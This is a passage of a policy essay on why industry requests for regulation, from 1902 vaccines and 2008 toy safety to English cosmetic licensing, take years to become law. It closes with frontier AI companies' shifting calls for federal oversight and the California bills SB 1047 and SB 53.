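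In autumn 1901 the St. Louis health department bled a horse that developed tetanus a few days later. The department's staff labeled the serum with the date of an earlier bleeding and gave it out untested, and 13 children died. In Camden, New Jersey, about 80 people caught tetanus soon after smallpox vaccinations, and 11 died. Junod (2002), in *Biologics Centennial*, puts the New Jersey deaths at nine. Camden's board of health thought the patients were infected later, when their scabs came off. But almost all the vaccine came from one company, H. K. Mulford of Philadelphia, and many people suspected the vaccine.

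Parents in Chicago began refusing antitoxin, and diphtheria deaths there rose by a third in November. In December, one doctor told a meeting that the distrust was more alarming than the deaths, according to *New York Medical Jurisprudence Society* (1902).

The companies also worried about being replaced. After the deaths, people debated whether the government should inspect private manufacturers or make the products itself. Boston's board of health wanted Massachusetts to make its own smallpox vaccine, and New York City already made and sold biologics. Mulford had sued several times to stop government production. A federal licence would let the companies say that the government had checked their products, which would weaken the case for replacing them.

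Senator John Spooner of Wisconsin introduced a licensing bill on 4 April 1902. President Theodore Roosevelt signed it 88 days later, on 1 July, about eight months after the deaths. Congress held no hearings, no floor debate and no recorded vote.

### Who was behind the 1902 bill

In the usual account, which Junod follows, the Medical Society of the District of Columbia proposed the law. The historian Jonathan Liebenau concluded instead that the large manufacturers initiated it. No document proves this, and the Public Health Service's papers on the bill are missing from the archives, but the circumstantial evidence is strong.

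Spooner was one of four Republicans who controlled the Senate's business, and they generally disliked regulation. The bill went to the committee for the District of Columbia, although a national bill on medicines should have gone to the Commerce Committee. The District committee's chairman, James McMillan of Michigan, had earlier taken up a complaint by the Detroit drug company Parke-Davis about free government vaccines for cattle. The medical society's endorsement mentioned the deaths in St. Louis, where the city had made the serum, but left out Camden, where a company was suspected.

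These senators treated the food bill very differently. Nelson Aldrich, another of the four, began holding it up with Spooner's help in June 1902, the month the Senate passed the vaccine bill. The same Senate rules applied to both bills, and senators then had no way to end a filibuster. The main difference was that some food producers were fighting the food bill, while no organised group seems to have fought the vaccine bill. Jurisdiction was not an obstacle either, since the leaders sent the bill to a friendly committee.

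The companies made no known public request, so this case has no delay of the kind measured in the others. Their silence may even have helped, because the law was meant to reassure the public and would have been less reassuring if people had known the manufacturers wanted it. In Yandle's terms, the manufacturers were bootleggers who stayed out of sight while the doctors acted as the Baptists. When Philip Morris campaigned openly a century later, health groups examined its favoured bills for loopholes.

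Congress also left most of the technical questions to officials. The Act required an annual licence for anyone who sold these products across state lines and an expiry date on the label, and it took its list of products from French and Italian laws. The officials' first procedural rules took effect in August 1903, and they added their first manufacturing requirement in 1906. Experts had known for years that such a law was needed. *The Diphtheria Cure* reported in 1895 that Joseph Kinyoun, who ran the federal government's bacteriology laboratory, had warned that worthless antitoxins would reach the American market and had described how Prussia was already testing antitoxins.

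Large manufacturers may also have wanted to burden smaller ones. A few weeks after the Act passed, Parke-Davis wrote to the Public Health Service that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us". Inspectors visited ten plants and at first failed four, two of which then fixed their faults. Several other firms closed rather than face inspection. *An Analysis of the United States and United Kingdom Smallpox Epidemics (1901–5)* counts four firms that went out of business. But strict inspection would also have restored public confidence, so Parke-Davis could have written its letter for either reason.

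### Toys, 2007 to 2008

In the summer of 2007, Mattel, the largest American toy maker, and other American companies recalled millions of toys made in China, many because the paint contained lead, which can damage children's brains. By September, American toy makers had asked the government to let the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, require a safety test for every toy before it went on sale. *In Turnaround, Industries Seek U.S. Regulations* (Lipton and Harris, 2007) reported the request in the *New York Times*.

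About eleven months later, in August 2008, President George W. Bush signed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which had passed both chambers almost unanimously. The Act required independent laboratories to test children's products. It went further than the toy makers' request by limiting lead in the whole product as well as in the paint. Congress could make the industry's existing voluntary toy standard compulsory, so it did not have to write a new one.

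Consumer advocates distrusted the industries that were asking for rules that year. "I am worried about industry lobbyists bearing gifts," Edmund Mierzwinski of the U.S. Public Interest Research Group told the *Times*. In *Regulatory Proposals from Industry Don't Address Underlying Problems*, Bass and Melberth (2007) named lead paint on toys among the hazards behind the proposals. Michaels (2007) thought that some industries had realised consumers would reject their products without mandatory rules, while others wanted to displace stricter state rules or get rid of lawsuits. This suspicion did not stop the toy bill. Democrats controlled Congress and could write stricter terms than the industry had proposed, whatever its motives were.

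The quick law soon caused trouble for small producers. Laboratories charge per design, so testing costs far more per toy for a carpenter than for a mass producer. Makers of handmade toys complained that Congress had written the rules for mass imports and that the rules would put them out of business. The commission postponed much of the testing. In August 2011 Congress told it to find cheaper tests for small producers or exempt those producers from some of the requirements.

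The large toy makers therefore gained an advantage over small ones, whether or not they had wanted it. Small makers then used politics to win back some of what they had lost. Stigler had observed the same thing in oil import quotas. Correcting the law took three years, more than three times as long as passing it.

### The other requests of 2007

The *Times* article is also useful as a sample. Lipton and Harris compiled their list of industries seeking federal rules before anyone knew which would succeed, so they could not have chosen cases by outcome.

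The results varied. Congress set efficiency standards for light bulbs that December. The 2008 Act gave makers of all-terrain vehicles the mandatory standard they wanted. They hoped it would stop cheap Chinese imports with poor brakes from undercutting them. Philip Morris had to wait until 2009 for the regulation it wanted. After California and Oregon required a bitter additive in antifreeze, manufacturers proposed a national rule, but there was still no federal law by 2011.

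A public scare and industry support did not bring a quick law on fresh produce. In 2006, contaminated spinach from one 50-acre farm in California sickened nearly 200 people in 26 states and killed a woman, and the industry lost almost its whole crop. Large growers, grocery stores and a leading consumer group then supported mandatory safety standards, but the health department was slow to endorse the idea. Congress did not require produce standards until January 2011, more than four years after the outbreak.

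Cigarette lighter makers had an even harder time. "We have had a very, very uphill battle trying to get regulation," their lawyer said. Like the toy makers, they dealt with the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and like the all-terrain vehicle makers, they worried about cheap Chinese imports. The commission's staff recommended against a mandatory lighter standard because they thought there were too few deaths and injuries to justify one.

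This is still a small sample, and a newspaper is likely to cover the larger and more vocal industries. Some were asking an agency for a rule, which is a different process from asking Congress for a law. But all of them faced the same administration and Congress in 2007, so those institutions alone can't explain why some waited months and others years.

### Cosmetic procedures in England

Anyone in England may inject an adult's lips with dermal filler, a gel that adds volume, without medical training. Botox needs a prescription, but a beautician can inject it. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Non-surgical Aesthetic and Cosmetic Treatments* (2025), an MP said that around 7.7 million people in the United Kingdom had cosmetic treatments, from Botox to facelifts, in 2023.

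The government asked Sir Bruce Keogh, medical director of the National Health Service, to review the industry after a French company sold breast implants filled with non-medical silicone. His report, the Department of Health's *Review of the Regulation of Cosmetic Interventions* (2013), said that people having non-surgical procedures had "no more protection and redress than someone buying a ballpoint pen". He wanted fillers available only on prescription, accredited qualifications for the people who inject them, and a central register of practitioners.

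Consulting Room's *Department of Health Responds to Keogh Review* noted with disappointment that the British government declined in February 2014 to make all practitioners register. One association of plastic surgeons asked for legislation on fillers to "follow swiftly", and another feared "business as usual". These are early requests from practitioners for binding rules, although surgeons who want limits on fillers are partly asking for fewer competitors.

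Campaigners for licensing got further in 2022. A coalition of 20 organisations drafted an amendment to the Health and Care Bill, and the government then put forward its own, according to *Improving the safety of cosmetic treatments*, a page by the Chartered Institute of Environmental Health. The resulting section 180 of the Health and Care Act 2022 came into force that July. It lets the health secretary ban people from performing listed procedures without a licence from the local council, and require licences for their premises.

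England's delay ended in 2022 if measured to enactment, but the Act only gave ministers a power to license practitioners. By December 2026, almost four and a half years later, they had not used it to license anyone, and salon practitioners' training had not changed.

### Consultations since 2023

The Act required ministers to consult before making regulations, and they opened a consultation in September 2023. They proposed three levels of risk. Licensed practitioners of any background could perform "green" procedures, such as light therapy. Beauticians could also perform "amber" ones, such as Botox and facial fillers, but only with a qualified health professional overseeing them. The government would restrict "red" procedures, such as injecting filler into the buttocks, to health professionals under the Care Quality Commission, which regulates clinics and hospitals.

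Ministers then missed most of the dates they had set.

| Step | Planned for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the 2023 consultation | Spring 2024 | August 2025 |
| Consultation on high-risk procedures | Early 2026, then spring 2026 | October 2026 |
| High-risk regulations go to Parliament | Spring 2027 | Not yet due |
| Licensing of lower-risk procedures | Within the current Parliament | No date set |

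A change of government in July 2024 accounts for some of the lost time. That September Alice Webb died after a non-surgical "Brazilian butt lift", an injection of filler into the buttocks. *The licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures in England* (2025), the Department of Health and Social Care's response to the consultation, sets out the new government's decision to deal with the most dangerous procedures first and develop licensing later.

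So a death moved one part of the plan up the agenda and probably delayed another. Victoria Brownlie of the British Beauty Council, a trade body, told MPs that respected practitioners would not perform butt lifts "under any circumstances". The rules ministers put first therefore mainly affect people on the fringe of the trade, while licensing for ordinary salons comes later. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Cosmetic cowboys crackdown continues with new restrictions* (2026) proposed unlimited fines for breaking the high-risk rules and again promised that licensing would follow. Some people in the industry said the plans did not go far enough, according to Healthcare Today's *Government cracks down on cosmetic surgery* (2026).

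Brownlie had asked for licensing within the current Parliament. She described a "policy vacuum" in which training companies sell short courses as government-compliant, though nobody yet knows what the government will require. The Women and Equalities Committee (2026), a group of MPs, agreed that the government was moving too slowly and thought the delay was making the industry complacent about regulating itself.

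### Why England has been slow

The need for expertise explains part of the delay. The department received more than 11,800 responses and still had to decide, for example, how deep a chemical peel must go before it counts as high-risk. But Scotland faced much the same questions and answered them faster. The Scottish government opened its own consultation in December 2024 with proposals close to England's, and its Act became law in May 2026, although the governing party had no majority in the Scottish Parliament. The Professional Standards Authority's *Non-surgical cosmetic procedures and how to improve safety* (2026) reports that Scotland has also passed a licensing order for lower-risk treatments, with full enforcement from September 2027.

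Practitioners also disagree about who should be allowed to perform which treatments. Some who responded to the consultation wanted to abolish the amber category. Lesley Blair, who heads an association of beauty therapists, told the committee that being a doctor does not automatically make someone competent at these treatments. Brownlie wanted apprenticeships as well as university courses, because many people in the trade are working mothers. Plastic surgeons said that only suitably qualified surgeons should perform butt lifts. Each group supports regulation, but the final rules will decide which of them can keep selling a treatment. The same was true of the whiskey distillers and baking powder makers who wanted different food laws.

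Little evidence supports the other explanations. The health department is in charge throughout, and nobody seems to have delayed licensing because they doubted the industry's sincerity. The trade is largely made up of small businesses, which normally struggle to campaign together, but campaigners had already drafted an amendment and persuaded ministers to legislate.

The English delay also makes veto points look less important. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons controls most of the House's timetable, and MPs very rarely reject regulations. Since July 2022 no committee chair or lone senator could have stopped a licensing scheme. Ministers had other things to do, or did not want to choose between doctors and beauticians. Some of the delay in Congress may have the same cause, with bills sitting in committee because the chair has more urgent business, even though no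 one there is determined to stop them.

England is an imperfect test of this because its longest recent delay came after the law had passed. The closest American parallel is the graphic warnings for cigarette packs, which were still missing more than 13 years after Congress ordered them. Lawsuits held up those warnings, whereas ministers themselves have caused most of the delay in England.

### What the three cases rule out

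The 1902 and 2008 laws show that Congress can act on an industry's wishes within a year, despite its many legislative stages. The toy law also shows that a bill can pass despite open distrust of the industry that wants it. The English case shows that a long delay can happen without any of Congress's obstacles.

We cannot tell from the two quick laws how much public fear mattered and how much industry support did, because both were present each time. Children had died or were at risk, and the leading producers wanted federal rules. Only a quick law passed without a scare, or one passed after a scare over a powerful industry's opposition, would help to separate the two effects. The spinach growers' wait and the delay since Alice Webb's death suggest that even fear and industry support together are sometimes not enough to produce a quick law. Three cases also cannot show how often such requests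 succeed. That would take a list of all such requests, including those that legislators granted so quickly that few people remember them.

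## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Eight of the nine cases began with a public request from producers or practitioners. Six of those requests led to a law, the egg farmers gave up, and the DNA companies are still waiting. The vaccine makers got a law in 1902 without any known public request.

| Case | Who asked | Request | Law | Delay | Main opponent | Preemption dispute | Focusing event | How the law differed from the request |
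|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drugs | Wholesale grocers | 1879 | June 1906 | 27 years | Rival producers, patent medicine makers | Yes, over states' powers | Press scandals, 1905–06 | Tougher on patent medicines than early drafts |
| Aviation | Aircraft makers and airlines | June 1921 | May 1926 | 4 years 11 months | Backers of a single air department | Yes, over flights within a state | Airship crash and Mitchell's charges, 1925 | Did not expressly override state licensing |
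| Cigarettes | Philip Morris | 2000 | June 2009 | About 9 years | Health groups until 2004, then the House and White House | Yes, over warnings and advertising | None | Much stricter |
| Chemicals | American Chemistry Council | August 2009 | June 2016 | 6 years 10 months | States and some environmental groups | Yes, the main dispute | None | Kept many state laws, tightened reviews of new chemicals |
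| Hen housing | United Egg Producers | July 2011 | None | Abandoned after 2 years 7 months | Beef and pork producers | Yes, over state cage laws | None | – |
| DNA screening | Leading manufacturers | February 2026 | None yet | 10 months so far | None organised | Not in Congress | None | – |
| Vaccines | No known public request | – | July 1902 | Cannot be measured | None organised | No | Tetanus deaths, 1901 | – |
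| Toys | American toy makers | September 2007 | August 2008 | 11 months | None strong | Not a main dispute | Recalls, 2007 | Also limited lead beneath the paint |
| Cosmetic procedures (England) | Plastic surgeons | February 2014 | 2022 | About 8 years, with no licences yet | Practitioners who disagree with each other | Not applicable | Faulty breast implants | Gave ministers a power but set no rules |

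Some of the starting dates are debatable. Philip Morris's wait would be 12 years if counted from the 1997 settlement, and the DNA companies' wait would be about 20 years if counted from their founding aims in 2006.

### The median delay

The median delay is about eight years, the length of England's delay, based on seven cases. These include the egg farmers, who still have no federal law, because they asked more than 15 years ago and their delay is already longer than the median. The DNA companies are left out because they have waited only ten months, and their total wait could be short or very long. The vaccine case is also left out because there is no request to count from.

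Leaving out the egg farmers because their request failed would lower the median to about seven and a half years and make Congress look faster than it was. Treating England as unfinished, since nobody there has a licence yet, would raise the median to a little over nine years.

The median delay of eight years is a poor estimate of how long industries usually wait. Most of these cases were included because they stalled, so the median was bound to be high. Even a random sample of seven would leave a lot of room for error. Each case would be equally likely to fall above or below the true median, so at least six of the seven would fall on the same side one time in eight. When that happened, the range from the second-shortest delay to the second-longest, roughly 5 to 27 years here, would miss the true median.

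### Ordinary lobbying is slow too

Whether these waits were unusual depends on how long other causes wait. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) studied 98 issues on which Washington lobbyists were working between 1999 and 2002. They drew organisations at random from lobbying reports, giving the most active a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each about the most recent federal issue they had dealt with, so the sample included obscure issues as well as famous ones. They interviewed 315 people and followed every issue for about four years.

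After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it had changed on 40 of them (41%), modestly on 13 and significantly on 27. Among the seven requests used for the median, only the toy makers' had produced a law within four years. If each request had the same 41% chance of success, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the seven succeeded. The comparison is rough, because advocates had already been working on two-thirds of the issues for at least two years when the study began. But it gives no strong reason to think Congress acts more slowly on an industry's request to be regulated than on other requests.

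Much of the delay may therefore need no special explanation. The only odd thing is that the industry's consent seems to have made so little difference, even though it ought to remove the biggest obstacle.

### Collective action

The collective action problem explains less of the delay than Olson's theory suggests. Philip Morris paid for its own campaign and still waited nine years. The chemical makers had a rich trade body, and the egg farmers had a cooperative that covered at least 90% of the country's laying hens. Food producers sent Congress drafts and witnesses for 25 years. Even England's small beauty businesses joined a coalition that drafted an amendment.

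The theory fits the DNA companies best, since they never ran a sustained campaign for a law, and it partly fits the aircraft makers.

Olson's reasoning is more useful for understanding the opponents. Whiskey blenders, cottonseed oil producers and pork farmers were compact groups that expected a bill to cost them a lot, and they organised quickly. An industry's request for regulation removes one potential opponent, but related industries may still oppose the bill.

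### Committee jurisdiction

Aviation is the only case with good evidence of a fight between committees, and even there nobody has linked the delay to a particular committee chair. The main bills on chemicals and hens each went to a single committee in each chamber.

Aviation was new in 1921, and committees usually fight over jurisdiction when a subject is new, according to King's *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (1994). King examined 2,534 hearings that the House Commerce Committee held between 1947 and 1990. In that time the committee received bills on 133 issues that extended its jurisdiction, about three a year. It gained 110 of them by linking the new issue to a subject it already controlled. For example, it used its authority over interstate transport to claim automobile safety in 1956.

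King's evidence also suggests that a contest over jurisdiction need not slow a bill down. The House parliamentarians, who are nonpartisan, must refer each new bill to a committee within 24 hours, and their decision sets a precedent. A chair who wants jurisdiction over a new subject therefore has a reason to introduce a bill early and hold hearings on it. The committee took up food additives, seat belts and toy safety in this way. But a committee can claim a subject and then pass nothing, and King did not measure how long bills took.

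Members care about their committees' jurisdiction. "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs," said one House chair quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes*. But Baughman argues in *Common Ground* that the problem is overstated because committees often bargain successfully. De Figueiredo (2011) finds in *Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes* that jurisdiction fights generally make policy more moderate, which is different from delaying it. Only 6.5% of the groups seeking change in the study by Baumgartner and colleagues mentioned disputes over jurisdiction or venue as an obstacle, compared with 27.8% that mentioned cost.

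### Distrust of the industry

Cigarettes are the clearest case of distrust delaying a law. Health groups that had long wanted regulation opposed the bills Philip Morris liked, and supported a stricter bill once the company had accepted it. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with chemicals, when three Democratic senators voted for the bill after its sponsors narrowed the preemption clauses.

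In both cases, critics objected to particular clauses. Assessing those objections meant judging whether the text gave regulators and states enough power, not whether the companies were sincere. Congress could also write stricter terms than the toy makers had requested, so suspicion did not stop the toy law.

Distrust of the industry explains much less in the other cases. A few animal advocates suspected the egg farmers, but beef and pork producers stopped the bill. Representative Nelson's talk of an "aviation trust" may have slowed the aviation bills a little. The DNA companies seem to have met hardly any suspicion, but the law they asked for still hasn't passed.

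### Missing expertise

A lack of expertise was a real obstacle only for DNA, where scientists could not agree on how to define a dangerous sequence, and for part of the delay in England. Congress had a usable food bill by 1881, workable aviation standards by 1925 and a text on tobacco by 1998, and the hen bill specified cage space to the square inch.

A lack of technical expertise could still have become a bigger obstacle in recent decades, because Congress has lost much of its technical staff. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise members on scientific questions. The office produced around 50 publications a year on a budget of about $22 million (AIP's FYI, *On the Edge*, 1995). The new Republican Congress withdrew the office's funding in 1995, and an attempt to save it failed in the Senate by 54 votes to 45 (COSSA, *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology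 Office*, 1995). The office closed on 29 September with a full-time staff of 143 (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996).

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, took over some of the work. It produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 (Sargent, 2020, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). In 2019 it set up a dedicated unit with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140.

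Committees also have fewer experts. House committees employed more than 2,000 people in 1978 but only 1,170 in 2023, Saksa reported in Roll Call. The House as a whole employed slightly more people than in the late 1970s, but many had moved from committees to members' personal offices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*. Personal staff spend much of their time on constituents and the press, so Congress probably lost expertise despite the larger total.

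These losses do not match the pattern of delays. The two longest completed waits in Congress were for food, which came long before the Office of Technology Assessment existed, and for cigarettes, where the text was ready before the campaign began. A smaller committee staff may matter more because it can work on fewer bills at once, even when it understands all of them.

### Scarce time

Congress and ministers can deal with only a small share of the proposals before them, so a bill can fail because everybody who could advance it has something more urgent to do. This happened to the telephone tax repeal, one of the 98 issues in the study by Baumgartner and colleagues. About a quarter of the groups seeking change in that study had no active opponent, and a third complained that officials or other groups weren't giving them attention or support.

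Cosmetic licensing in England since 2022 and DNA screening both fit this explanation well. In the 1890s Senate, supporters of a food law kept hearing that other business was more pressing.

Senators who dislike a bill also say they have no time for it, so the excuse is hard to test. One way is to see how members vote once a leader makes time. When Roosevelt insisted on a vote in June 1906, the House passed the food bill by 241 to 17. The margin suggests that opponents in the House had for some time been using the lack of time to delay the bill, though the scandals had certainly changed some votes too.

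When Baumgartner and colleagues tested which factors predicted success, groups that complained of inattention did no worse than the others. The researchers think well-resourced groups may report more obstacles simply because they understand Washington better.

The administration's support made a much clearer difference. When the administration was defending existing policy, a group seeking change had an estimated 6% chance of getting at least some of it within two years, compared with 24% when it wasn't. Presidents can't schedule votes, but they can persuade congressional leaders to do so. Roosevelt and Coolidge both did this, and the cigarette bill passed five months after Obama replaced a president who had opposed it.

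Mahoney (2025), in *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, argues that it became harder in the 1970s for an industry to get a law by dealing with a single committee chair. Until then, chairs rose by seniority, held their posts for years and could usually deliver or block a bill. House and Senate Democrats then made it easier to remove chairs, and subcommittees multiplied, which gave bills more places to get stuck. Mahoney concludes that Congress can no longer supply legislation "any time the price is right".

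His argument is mainly about laws that controlled prices and kept competitors out, which industries wanted more than they wanted safety inspections. The nine cases show no obvious break in the 1970s. Aviation bills stalled in the House for almost five years when chairs were strong, and the toy bill took 11 months to pass once chairs were weaker. A powerful chair could also ignore a bill for as long as he liked.

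Mahoney is more convincing about large packages of loosely related measures, which he says now include most major policy changes. Supporters tried to pass the cigarette bill as part of a tax bill and the hen bill as part of the farm bill. But the practice is older than the reforms, since the 1906 meat inspection law was part of an agricultural spending bill.

### Agreement that "something" is needed

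In most of the slow cases, nearly everyone wanted a law, but they wanted different ones. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted labels that would embarrass the blenders, and 300 food manufacturers approved of a substitute bill that left out patent medicines. Philip Morris and the health groups both wanted the Food and Drug Administration to regulate cigarettes but disagreed about how much power it should have. English surgeons and beauticians both support licensing but disagree about who should be allowed to inject what.

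A general call for regulation hides these disagreements because it leaves out the terms people care about. The disagreements emerge only when somebody writes a bill, and by then the industry's request has already made passing a law look easy. Baumgartner and colleagues found rival groups seeking different changes on 22 of the 98 issues they studied, so this problem is not limited to regulation.

The most common disagreement was over state law. It came up in all five American cases where producers waited more than four years or gave up, though it was central only in the chemicals case. A firm can sincerely want a national standard and still prefer no federal law to one that leaves 50 state standards in place.

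The egg farmers tried to avoid this trouble by settling the terms with the Humane Society first, but they still failed. Their agreement did not include the beef and pork producers, who disagreed that federal law should cover farm animals' housing at all.

### What focusing events do

The vaccine law passed about eight months after the tetanus deaths, and the aviation law about eight months after the *Shenandoah* crashed. Roosevelt signed the food law less than nine months after *Collier's* began its articles on patent medicines. The toy law came about a year after the first big recalls. These intervals are similar even though the producers had been asking for regulation for 27 years in one case and only weeks in another.

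A focusing event gives leaders a reason to spend time on a bill and makes obstruction embarrassing, but it doesn't supply the text. Each of these laws drew on existing material, such as a draft, a foreign law or a voluntary standard, which helps explain why Congress could finish so quickly.

The effect of alarming events is easy to exaggerate, because people looking for the cause of a law can usually find such an event shortly before it. Neither the contaminated spinach of 2006 nor Alice Webb's death in 2024 led to quick rules, and the cigarette and chemical laws passed without an alarming event. Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much attention an issue received from the press and government and whether policy changed. The correlation after four years was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. However, their measure counted ordinary news coverage and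 congressional activity, which frighten people less than a child's death does.

### Wansley's case for useful capture

Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists can want the same law for different reasons. *Virtuous Capture* (Wansley, 2015) goes further and argues that reformers should strengthen businesses that would profit from good regulation. Its main example is a carbon tax, which oil and coal companies can block today. If the government subsidises clean energy firms, those firms may grow powerful enough to lobby for the tax. Their motive would be profit, but the public would still benefit.

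Wansley gives three reasons why the oil and coal companies might not also block the subsidies. Managers and lobbyists may care too little about distant threats. A group powerful in Washington may be weak in some states. And it takes less influence to win a subsidy than to impose a tax or restriction on somebody else.

Aviation supports the point about subsidies. Congress gave private companies air mail contracts in 1925, a year before it agreed to license their pilots, and the contracts attracted investors who wanted safer flying. The egg and chemical cases support the point about states. Pork producers could stop a bill in Congress but not a ballot measure in California, and state laws led egg farmers and chemical makers to support federal regulation.

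But the pork producers were looking ahead when they fought a bill that exempted them by name. They worried that it might one day lead to a bill about pigs. An industry with full-time lobbyists may notice this kind of threat sooner than Wansley expects.

His strategy also depends on knowing in advance which regulation is good. Straight whiskey makers and cream of tartar firms would both have profited from a food law, but alum baking powder was not the poison the cream of tartar firms said it was. Firms reliably support rules that they profit from, whether or not the rules are good. Philip Morris's support was useful because health groups were strong enough to change the bill. Without them, its support might have produced the weak law of 2001. Capture of this sort probably serves the public only when someone else can bargain over the terms.

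### Whether waiting improved the laws

Delay made some of these laws better. The cigarette law of 2009 required larger warnings and gave regulators more power than Philip Morris had offered in 2001. The early food bills were too mild to worry patent medicine makers. Congress passed the toy law quickly, then needed three years to fix the problems it caused small producers.

Whether a better law is worth the wait depends on how much better it is. Suppose a weak law would prevent *m* injuries a year starting now, and a strong law would prevent *s* a year but only after a wait of *T* years. The strong law catches up after

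*sT* / (*s* − *m*) years.

If the weak law prevents 100 injuries a year starting today, and the strong law prevents 150 a year but starts eight years later, the two will have prevented the same total 24 years from today. If the strong law prevents 300 a year, the totals will be equal after 12 years.

The best argument for holding out is that Congress often leaves a weak law alone, as the formula assumes. Congress took 40 years to rewrite the chemicals law of 1976. Firms that have adapted to a weak law will defend it, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of the status quo usually win.

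Most of the waiting did not improve the laws, however. Bargaining improves a bill, but a bill can sit in committee for years without anyone bargaining over it. The main terms of the cigarette law were settled by 2004, five years before it passed. The aviation law of 1926 was close to what Hoover's committee had recommended in 1921. Negotiators worked out the chemical bill's most important concessions on state law in a few weeks in April 2015, nearly six years after the industry asked for regulation.

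The harm done in the meantime is harder to measure. Accidents involving itinerant pilots injured 100 people in 1922 alone, though the 1926 law would not have covered all of those pilots. Americans bought remedies containing undisclosed morphine and alcohol throughout the 27 years of the food campaign. After the egg bill failed, some states went on to require cage-free housing, which was better for hens than the bill's enriched cages. The defeat brought no legal protection to hens in other states.

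### Which explanations hold up best

Disagreement over terms is the best-supported explanation for stalling. It was serious in all six cases where producers waited more than four years or gave up, and mild or absent in the two quick ones. It can also cause a long delay when there are few other obstacles, as it did for chemicals, where the industry had money, dealt with a single committee in each chamber and eventually had the support of both parties.

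Scarce time is the next explanation, and it best explains the delays in DNA screening, where there is little to argue about, and in England since 2022. Both explanations came from these cases, so we should expect them to fit, and they need testing on requests that nobody has yet studied. Disputes and scarce time also make each other worse. A disputed bill needs more hours of debate, which makes leaders less willing to schedule it, and without a deadline the people in the dispute have little reason to settle.

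Distrust ranks third among the causes of delay. It caused a long delay only when the terms were still undecided and the industry's critics could not write stricter ones, as happened with cigarettes until 2004.

The collective action problem matters mainly when legislative time is short. If Congress took up every sensible bill, the DNA companies would not need a campaign. Aviation is the one good example of jurisdiction causing a stall, and there the jurisdiction dispute was hard to separate from the argument about an independent air force.

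Lack of expertise alone is the least supported explanation. The industry usually has the missing knowledge and is willing to share it, and legislators can leave the details to an agency, as Congress did with vaccines in 1902. Lack of expertise becomes a serious obstacle when legislators trust neither the industry's experts nor the agency, or when nobody yet knows the answer.

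## Frontier AI companies and Congress, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. More than three and a half years later, Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI. That is already about a year longer than the egg farmers' campaign lasted. Three states have passed laws in the meantime.

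### Licences, audits, disclosure and preemption

Altman's request was unusually specific for a first request, though he did not bring a bill. He wanted a new agency to license any AI project above a certain level of capability, and to withdraw the licence from a company that broke safety standards. He also wanted developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves, and independent experts to audit the results.

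AI companies have since used the word "regulation" for several different things.

| Date | Who | Request | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman | Licences, safety standards and independent audits for the most capable models | – |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Testing and auditing of new, more powerful models | – |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Voluntary cooperation with the federal government | Displace them |
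| May 2025 | Altman | A light federal framework | One national standard instead |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Compulsory disclosure of safety plans and test results | Amodei had opposed a ten-year freeze on them |
| September 2026 | Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI | Greater government oversight | – |

These requests would limit a company to very different degrees. A licensing requirement lets the government stop a model before anyone uses it. An audit shows whether a company is keeping its promises, while a disclosure rule only makes the company publish them. OpenAI and Anthropic already published safety plans, so a disclosure law would have required little more of them. Preemption by itself removes state rules without adding federal ones.

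By 2025 Altman had dropped the main part of his request. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that May, the chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe's "heavy-handed" prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was leading, and European law covers far more than the most capable models, but Altman also said he had become more afraid that regulation would go too far. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to exempt AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation.

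Anthropic's requests changed less. In October 2024 it urged governments to act within 18 months, a period that ended in April 2026 without a federal law. Its July 2025 proposal would have covered only the largest developers, for example those with $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly research and capital spending. It would have required them to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of the tests on each model, and made it illegal to lie about compliance.

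On 12 September 2026, technology leaders again called for more oversight. The Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) named Amodei, Altman and Musk among them. "Oversight" could mean any of the requests in the table, so lawmakers still had to work out which one was meant, as they had in 2023.

### How the companies treated actual bills

The companies had an early chance to support a specific bill in 2024, when California State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047. It would have required safety plans, a shutdown mechanism and outside audits for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed the bill that August, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that he too would prefer a federal law, but Congress had not passed one. The Maryland Tech Council had made OpenAI's argument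 against a DNA screening bill three years earlier.

Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including the removal of a proposed state regulator, and got many of them. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had already made certain commitments to federal or European authorities. It also subpoenaed Encode, an advocacy group that had campaigned for the bill, for its communications about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was behind its critics. Both OpenAI and Anthropic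 spoke in favour of New York's RAISE Act when Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December 2025, after negotiations had brought it closer to California's law.

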